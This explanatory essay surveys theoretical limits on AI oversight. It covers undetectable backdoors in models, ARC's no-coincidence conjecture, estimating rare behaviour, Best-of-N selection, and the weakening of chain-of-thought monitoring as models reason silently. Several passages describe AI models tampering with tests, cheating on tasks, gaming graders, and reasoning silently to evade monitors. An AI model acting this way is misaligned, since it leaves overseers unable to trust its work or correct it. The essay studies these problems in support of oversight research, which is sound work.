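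With unlimited computing time, the defender can win by relearning the model. She runs the model she received on a random sample of inputs and uses the results to predict how an ordinary model from the class would answer on the suspicious input. If the model she received answers differently, she suspects a backdoor. This works because the backdoor changes so few answers that her sample will probably miss them, so her prediction follows the original model. She makes the result more reliable by repeating the procedure with fresh samples and taking a majority vote.

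Her chance of success depends on the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that models in the class can label in every possible way. The VC dimension also determines roughly how many examples a learner with unlimited time needs. Christiano and colleagues proved that the best possible defender fails with probability proportional to the VC dimension times ε, up to the 50 percent failure rate of a blind guess.

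For example, linear rules that combine 999 yes-or-no measurements and a threshold have a VC dimension of 1,000. If the backdoor may change one answer in a million, the defender can use samples of about 200,000 inputs, and the bounds in the proof limit her failure rate to at most about 1.5 percent. But if the backdoor may change one answer in a thousand, she can't win in general. The attacker can take 1,000 inputs that the class can label in every possible way, choose the labels at random and then flip one. The result is another random labeling, so no amount of computing can reveal the change.

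The general strategy takes exponential time because its learning method does. But if an efficient algorithm can learn the class and ε is small enough, the defender can make the strategy efficient by using that algorithm instead and keeping the rest. For example, linear rules with correct labels are efficiently learnable, so an efficient defender can protect them.

Richer classes do have a computational gap. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can deliberately build models whose backdoors no efficient inspector can detect, even when given the triggering input. An inspector with unlimited time would almost always detect these backdoors, because they change a vanishingly small share of the models' answers.

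### When defence is easier than learning

Defence doesn't always require learning. A decision tree is made up of yes-or-no questions about an input. Each answer leads to another question or to a leaf, the end of a branch, which gives the tree's output. Christiano and colleagues showed that when all inputs are equally likely, a defender only has to count the questions used for the suspicious input and report a backdoor if the number is unusually large.

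Suppose each tree has at most 1,000 leaves. A random input has at most a 1 in 2^21 chance, or about 1 in 2 million, of reaching any particular leaf more than 20 questions deep. There are at most 1,000 such leaves, so fewer than 0.1 percent of inputs need more than 20 questions, and an honest tree will rarely raise an alarm on a random input.

If the trigger takes 20 questions or fewer in both the original and the backdoored tree, then every input with the same answers to those questions, at most 40 in total, ends at the same two leaves. The two trees would then disagree on at least 1 in 2^40 inputs, or about one in a trillion. If the backdoor must be rarer than that, the trigger must take more than 20 questions in at least one tree. That tree is almost certainly the backdoored one, because the trigger was a random input for the original, so the number of questions reveals the backdoor.

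This check takes no longer than running the tree once. Known algorithms for learning decision trees need many more runs, and it is unclear whether any efficient algorithm can learn them from random examples alone. Christiano and colleagues call the defence mechanistic because it looks at how the model reached its answer, which is the kind of inspection an overseer would want for larger models.

The idea is harder to apply to logical formulas. A defender might check whether an input gives any gate a combination of values that the gate almost never receives. Thomas Read found a formula with a backdoor on a single input in which every gate receives every combination at least one-eighth of the time, so the defender can't detect the backdoor this way. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes a rare combination, but the defender has to know which form to look for. Christiano and colleagues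 leave open whether an efficient defence exists for formulas in general.

### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

For larger models, the hope for inspection depends on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's proposal that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. For example, if 11 percent of the digits of pi turned out to be 3s, mathematicians would expect an explanation. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turned this idea into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which never send two different inputs to the same output.

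Let C be a reversible circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. C has property P if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that ends in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time verifier, which receives C and an advice string, such that

- for every C with property P, some advice string of length polynomial in the size of C makes the verifier accept
- for 99 percent of random reversible circuits, no advice string makes it accept.

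If n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved randomly, each of their outputs would have about a 1 in 1,024 chance of ending in ten zeros too. About 1,024 outputs would then do so, and the chance of getting none is around 1 in 10^445. A circuit with property P should therefore have some structure that explains it. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has the property because it turns the final zeros into ones. The conjecture is that somebody could always point out such structure in a reasonably short message.

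If the second condition covered all circuits without property P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most theorists reject. The weaker condition lets a verifier accept evidence that falls short of proof. For example, a circuit that leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the others with no apparent pattern has property P with a probability of about 37 percent. A verifier could accept every circuit of this kind, even though most of them lack the property, because they make up a tiny share of random circuits.

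As of 2026 the conjecture appears to be open, and it may stay that way. If NP equals coNP, the conjecture is true, so refuting it would also prove that P differs from NP. The center thinks that if the conjecture is true, it probably can't be proved from the usual axioms of mathematics. Someone could still find a verifier that seems to work, which would be good evidence for the conjecture. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) proves that, under an additional assumption, a slightly weaker version would imply much stronger ones.

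*Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) moved the question closer to AI. Dunbar and Aaronson showed by an approximate calculation that wide networks with random weights give nearly independent outputs for different inputs only if their activation function, the formula each unit applies, is nonlinear and averages to zero on normally distributed inputs. They proposed a version of the conjecture for such networks with n inputs and n outputs. The supposedly rare property is that none of the 2^n inputs made of +1s and −1s gives an all-negative output.

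As written, that property isn't rare. Each input has a 2^−n chance of an all-negative output, so the expected number of such inputs is one. If the outputs are nearly independent, about 37 percent of random networks have no such input. No verifier could accept all of these networks and still reject 99 percent of random networks. Restricting the property to half of the outputs would probably fix the statement.

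Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether the conjecture is true. They argue that if it is true, rare behavior probably leaves traces that make interpretability feasible. If it is false, inscrutable circuits may be common, and we should expect to find them inside AI models.

### Estimating outputs without sampling

The Alignment Research Center has made more progress on a different task, estimating how often a model does something. The usual method is to run the model on many random inputs and count, which works poorly for rare events. The center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a catastrophe that happens only when three conditions hold at once. If each has a one-in-a-million chance, and we can tell from the model's structure that they are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is 10^−18. Sampling would need around 10^18 runs to estimate that chance directly, but estimating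 each condition separately takes about 3 million runs in total.

The center conjectures that something similar is always possible. An algorithm that reasons from a model's structure should do at least as well as sampling in the same time, if it is given a suitable explanation of that structure that is at most a constant factor longer than the model. The algorithm is not allowed to assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. If its only information were that the model output 1 on each of 100 tested inputs, out of 2^n possible inputs, it would estimate the average output as 100/2^n, while a sampler would estimate it as 1.

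*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to estimate the average output of simple networks with random weights without running any inputs through them. The method starts with a bell-curve distribution of inputs and calculates, layer by layer, the approximate averages and correlations of the network's internal values, along with some higher-order statistics. For a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, it is faster than sampling by a factor of the network's width, ignoring constants. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, and the experiments used more common ones.

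In networks 256 units wide with two hidden layers, the method's squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's for the same amount of arithmetic. With four hidden layers, it was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling.

The method did especially well on rare events. In one test, it used about as much arithmetic as running the network on 5,695 inputs. Estimating from that many random samples is worse than guessing zero for any event rarer than about 1 in 5,700. The method's typical error was under 30 percent for events a hundred times rarer than that.

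These guarantees apply only to wide, untrained networks. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to copy another, but this worked slightly less well than ordinary training with a similar amount of arithmetic. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the center's post about the paper, calls trained networks "clearly essential" for practical use and describes work on them as still in progress.

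Even a perfect estimate of this kind wouldn't fully answer Christiano's question. An overseer who learns that a model tampers with its tests once in a billion cases still doesn't know whether a given case is one of them. She could use the estimate to train the model to tamper less often, but only if she already had a formal definition of tampering. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the detection of unusual mechanisms as "mostly on the back burner" because nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

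### What if nobody built the model to hide anything?

The cryptographic result depends on a builder who deliberately disguises a backdoor. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like their construction. That is a good reason not to use the result to make predictions about trained models, but it doesn't show that trained models are easy to inspect.

The Fermat test is hard to improve on, even though nobody designed it to be confusing. If a predictor ended up with a similar shortcut, the overseer would face the same difficulty even if neither the model nor its makers were deceptive. Christiano and colleagues also consider it much more plausible that a trained model is obfuscated in a looser sense. Ordinary networks are already hard to reverse engineer.

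Training also selects models that look good to the people and programs that grade them, and a model that misleads its graders can score as well as one that does the task. If a company uses an inspection tool as part of the grade, training will favor models that pass the inspection, whether they are sound or have faults the tool misses. The longer a company trains against the same tool, the less it can rely on the assumption that the model isn't concealing anything.

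However, an overseer usually has more than the finished model. In the backdoor game, the defender sees only the result of the attacker's work, and she could easily detect the trigger if she also had the secret information he used. A company that trains a model has the training data and can record every step of training. The center hopes to use such records by noting each new piece of structure as training adds it to the weights, with an amount of compute comparable to the training itself.

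However, a complete record doesn't guarantee a fast answer. AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, without training data from people. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine the whole network, so it has a very short description. But working out the network from that description means repeating the training, which would give the same weights without explaining how they produce a move. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* suggests that useful advice might be a series of longer programs that each run faster, but says that the center doesn't yet fully understand any nontrivial problem of this kind.

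If an efficient inspector couldn't detect a mechanism in a trained model even with the model's full training record, that would be strong evidence that hidden mechanisms can arise without anyone designing them. Researchers could look for such a case in small networks. There, they can search exhaustively for the inputs that trigger an unusual mechanism, then test whether an efficient inspector also recognizes those inputs.

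## Are the hard cases the ones that oversight will meet?

Real oversight problems probably won't look like the random problems that theorists study. But an overseer can still meet misleading cases far more often than she would by chance, because the company selects what she sees, and that selection depends partly on her own judgement.

### Random problems and selected ones

Average-case hardness always refers to a stated random model. In planted clique, coin tosses decide nearly every link in the network. Programmers reuse familiar patterns and try to write code their colleagues can read, so a typical program has a lot of structure that a coin-toss network lacks. Lechner and colleagues mention AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It seems to solve an NP-hard problem, but they think it has learned something about the proteins that nature produces. A proof that random instances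 are hard doesn't apply to instances like those.

However, an overseer doesn't see typical programs either. Suppose the code reviewer gives a top mark to a faulty program in 1 case out of 1,000. An AI writes 1,000 candidate programs, and the company keeps the one she scores highest. The chance that at least one candidate fools her is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63

Whether the company picks that candidate depends on the other candidates. Suppose excellent programs also get the top mark, everything else scores lower, and the company breaks ties at random.

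| Number of candidates | Chance that at least one fools her | Chance of picking one that does, if 1 in 100 is excellent | Same, if 1 in 100,000 is excellent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 10% | 6% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9% | 63% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 9% | 99% |

Selection does the most damage on tasks where excellent answers are rare, and those are the tasks where a company would most want a very capable AI.

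Best-of-N, a common technique, keeps the highest-scoring of N answers. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines reward hacking by a threshold past which further selection raises the score but lowers the true quality. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that Best-of-N has this problem when N is large. It also gives a more pessimistic selection method whose results don't get worse as N grows. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measured quality by how often an answer wins a pairwise comparison. Best-of-N can still have the problem by that measure, but they found a simple variant that provably avoids it.

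A cruder form of caution is to pick at random from the 100 highest-scoring of the 1,000 candidates. The company then has only about a 1 percent chance of picking a program that fools the reviewer, but if excellent programs are rare, it will usually pass over those too.

Selection favors whatever the overseer judges badly, which needn't be computationally hard. The easiest way to get a faulty program past this reviewer is probably to write tidy code with confident comments, and a colleague who knows that she tends to trust such code could correct for it. So the selection argument doesn't show that oversight will run into computational hardness soon. Hardness would matter more as overseers improved, because each new tool removes the faults it can detect, and any faults that no efficient tool can detect would make up a growing share of the rest.

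### What growth rates say about a fixed size

An algorithm that counts as efficient because it runs in polynomial time may still be too slow to use on a given input. Kunisky and Mao's most sensitive algorithm for planted clique takes at most about n^4.2 steps on a graph with n vertices. For a million vertices, that bound is about 10^25 steps, ignoring constants. A supercomputer doing 10^18 steps a second would need six months to run that many, and a desktop computer doing 10^11 would need five million years.

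An algorithm that isn't efficient in the theorist's sense can also be usable in practice. The best known way to find the largest clique in a random network takes about n^(½ log2 n) steps. With 1,000 vertices, that is about 10^15 steps, or roughly a day at ten billion steps a second. Conversely, a proven speedup may not help in practice. OpenAI's 2026 algorithm for satisfiability is proven to beat exhaustive search only on inputs larger than anyone will ever meet.

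A task that is efficient in theory can still take people too long. Reading a program takes time proportional to its length, which complexity theory counts as very efficient. But at 200 lines an hour, a reviewer would need 5,000 hours to read a million lines, or about two and a half years of full-time work. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, no known research addresses how people could keep up with the amount of work that automated AI researchers would produce.

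How fast a method's running time grows with input size matters more when the tasks keep getting bigger. If an overseer's computing budget grows 1,000-fold, a method that takes n² steps lets her handle inputs about 32 times larger. If she needs to find the largest clique in a random network, the same increase only takes her from 1,000 vertices to about 1,900. A hardness conjecture is therefore weak evidence about whether she can check today's programs, and somewhat better evidence about whether she could keep up with programs that grow every year.

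### The AI is bounded too

Lechner and colleagues object to treating the AI as if it could compute anything, as discussions of oversight often do. They cite the extended Church-Turing thesis, which holds that an ordinary or quantum computer can efficiently simulate any physical computing device. If the thesis is right, even a superhuman AI is unlikely to solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems.

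Hardness can therefore protect the overseer. Suppose she asks an AI to submit a cryptographic hash of its program, a short fingerprint of the code, before she chooses her tests. She can quickly check whether the program she tests matches that hash, so to swap in a different program afterwards, the AI would need one with the same hash. With a good 256-bit hash function, the best known general attack on ordinary computers takes about 2^256 attempts to match a given hash, or about 2^128 if the AI prepares both programs in advance.

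The AI has the advantage when it creates the problem, because planting a clique is far easier than finding one. An AI that writes a program from scratch can likewise build in a fault without searching for one. It has much less freedom if it has to repair a program that somebody else wrote and the overseer picks random tests after the AI commits to an answer.

So hardness favors the overseer when the AI has to search for a deceptive answer, has no shortcut, and can't tell in advance how she will check it. Extra checks then help a great deal. If a second check is also wrong in 1 case out of 1,000, and its errors are independent of the reviewer's, only one candidate in a million passes both by mistake. The chance that at least one of 1,000 candidates gets through falls from 63 percent with the reviewer alone to 0.1 percent with both checks. But an AI that understands both checks may be able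 to construct a candidate that passes them, which would make this calculation far too optimistic.

Training faces similar limits. Gradient descent would need an infeasible number of examples to learn an arbitrary parity on ten of 1,000 bits, so ordinary training is unlikely to produce a backdoor whose trigger depends on such a rule. Someone could still insert one by editing the weights. This argument also doesn't rule out simpler mechanisms that are hard to recognize, like the Fermat test.

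Giving the overseer's AI as much computing power as the AI it supervises may not be enough either. According to UK AISI, prover-estimator debate relies on the estimator having more computing power than the prover by some factor. In its agenda, UK AISI asks for protocols that work with less.

### Reasoning that nobody writes down

AI systems have also been poor at solving hard problems without writing out their reasoning, which has helped overseers. Developers often have a second model monitor this text, known as the chain of thought. If a harmful plan takes more reasoning than the AI can do silently, some of the plan should appear in the text.

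That protection is getting weaker. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without any written working, according to UK AISI results reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The models that UK AISI had tested before could solve only problems that would take at most about 6 minutes. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes this as one of several weakening properties on which monitoring depends. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues say in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some of these properties are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

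The trend will probably continue. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that models reason better without visible steps when pretraining makes them better at predicting text, and after some architectural changes. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can also make models better at controlling the content of their written reasoning. The paper calls measures of these two abilities imperfect proxies for how well a monitor will work.

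Suppose an AI cheats on 5 percent of tasks, and its transcript looks exactly the same whether it cheats or not. For someone who reads only the transcript, the best possible estimate of the chance that the AI cheated is still 5 percent, even with unlimited computing time. The limit comes from missing information, so it isn't a computational gap.

The information may still exist inside the model. An overseer who has the weights, the input and any random numbers used can rerun the computation and record every internal value. The silent reasoning is somewhere in those values, but extracting it can be computationally hard. Whether the limit is informational or computational therefore depends on what the developer lets the overseer see.

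### Counting messages instead of steps

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, described his main lower bound as "a fundamental computational barrier to scalable alignment". *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, the version published in 2026, calls it information-theoretic instead. That description is better because the bound is on the number of bits agents must exchange, even with unlimited computation.

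The setting has N agents, who may be people or AIs, and M objectives. Each objective comes with a set of possible states of the world and gives every state a score between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs and different partial information about the true state. They exchange messages until, with high probability, any two of them expect nearly the same score on every objective, to within ε. Nayebi proved that for some objectives and starting beliefs, every protocol must exchange at least on the order of

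M × N² × log(1/ε) bits

For 10 agents, 100 objectives and a tolerance of 0.01, the bound is about 66,000 bits, up to a constant factor, or as much data as a few pages of text. It becomes prohibitive only if the number of objectives or agents is enormous, as it might be if developers tried to specify every human value separately.

A stronger bound also depends on D, the number of possible states:

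M × N² × (Dν + log(1/ε)) bits

Here ν measures how far apart the agents' starting beliefs are. This bound needs several more assumptions:

- Each bit of a message can change the relative likelihood of two states by at most a fixed factor.
- The agents' initial information links all the states together, with exactly one chain between any two of them.
- The agents first construct a shared set of starting beliefs by a particular method, and only then work toward agreement.

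These assumptions raise the bound enormously. For two agents with one objective, a tolerance of 0.01, ν = 0.1 and a state made up of 100 yes-or-no facts (so D is 2^100), the general bound is about 27 bits and the stronger one is about 5 × 10^29, again ignoring constants. Nayebi considers the limit on each bit realistic because agents usually update their beliefs gradually. But a protocol that breaks any of the assumptions might need far fewer bits. If two agents start with the same beliefs, a 2005 result by Aaronson that Nayebi cites removes the dependence on D. Agreeing to within 0.1 with a 10 percent chance of failure then takes on the order of 1,000 messages.

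Nayebi does account for computation when he analyzes agents with limited computing power, who estimate each other's beliefs by sampling. The running time he guarantees grows exponentially with D. In one example with two agents and very loose requirements, the bound on the number of steps has trillions of digits. This is an upper bound for one protocol, so it doesn't show that agreement has to take that long.

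He also proved a lower bound for sampling protocols of this type. If two agents' beliefs differ by ν, they may need on the order of 1/ν samples to notice, so a difference of one in a billion could take a billion samples. He concludes that reward hacking is inevitable somewhere in a large state space, because no feasible number of samples covers every rare case. The bound doesn't apply to an overseer who reasons from a model's structure, but the Alignment Research Center has shown how to do that only for simple random networks.

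Agents can also meet Nayebi's criterion for agreement while all being wrong, because it requires only that they expect similar scores. His theorems therefore don't measure how much of the truth an overseer can extract from her evidence.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues for another kind of limit, that no general guarantee is possible when a checker must certify an AGI before each change to it. The title refers to Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which says that no algorithm, however slow, can decide for every logical sentence whether some finite structure satisfies it. Such results apply to a checker that must give the right verdict in every case. An overseer can instead refuse to approve any system she can't certify, though she will then reject some safe ones.

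### Which limit will matter most?

Researchers disagree about how much to invest in impossibility results. UK AISI wants more of them, and in its agenda it asks for examples of tasks that people would want an AI to do but for which a weak verifier provably can't guarantee safety. The history of debate supports this approach, since researchers designed prover-estimator debate to deal with a flaw in recursive debate that obfuscated arguments had exposed. Nayebi uses his bounds in a similar way, to recommend agreeing on a small set of objectives and concentrating oversight on the situations where mistakes would be most dangerous.

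Designing a protocol around a hard case has drawbacks, though, and the effort is wasted if the case never arises. Prover-estimator debate is designed to handle obfuscated arguments, but its guarantee that a prover can win doesn't cover arguments that a single error would overturn. A developer who never encountered obfuscated arguments might do better with a simpler protocol.

Other researchers hope that real systems have enough structure for heuristics to work. UK AISI's agenda also includes projects of this kind. One would develop heuristic arguments that a machine can check, for example by assuming that certain facts about a model are independent unless there is a known reason they are related. Another would treat a model as a small circuit that calls on poorly understood subprocesses. Most encryption needs large circuits, so the proofs that backdoors can be undetectable might not apply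 to such models.

Selection is the main threat to this approach. If a company uses the overseer's tests to choose among thousands of models, the chosen model's errors may tend to be ones the tests miss. Independence may be a sensible assumption about a model that nobody has optimized against those tests.

A third group expects human error and missing information to matter before computational hardness does. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, argue that an overseer who can verify a claim computationally still has other limitations, because the framing of true evidence can affect how she interprets it. UK AISI adds that an AI could exploit an underspecified task, such as giving research advice, by choosing from several equally plausible answers one that makes later misuse easier.

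Adding more human judges may not help much either. UK AISI notes that people's biases are highly correlated, both over time and between judges. Suppose five reviewers are each wrong on 10 percent of programs. A majority vote would be wrong on about 0.9 percent if their errors were independent, but still on 10 percent if they all made the same mistakes.

UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, based partly on 25 interviews with experts, examines how growing capabilities could weaken audits before release, monitoring during use and investigations after an incident. For current systems, the evidence best supports the third group. Researchers have measured the growth of silent reasoning in the strongest models, but nobody has yet measured a computational gap in a real oversight task. This could change if developers gave overseers full access to models' internals, because more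 of the remaining difficulty would then come from computing the answer from the evidence.
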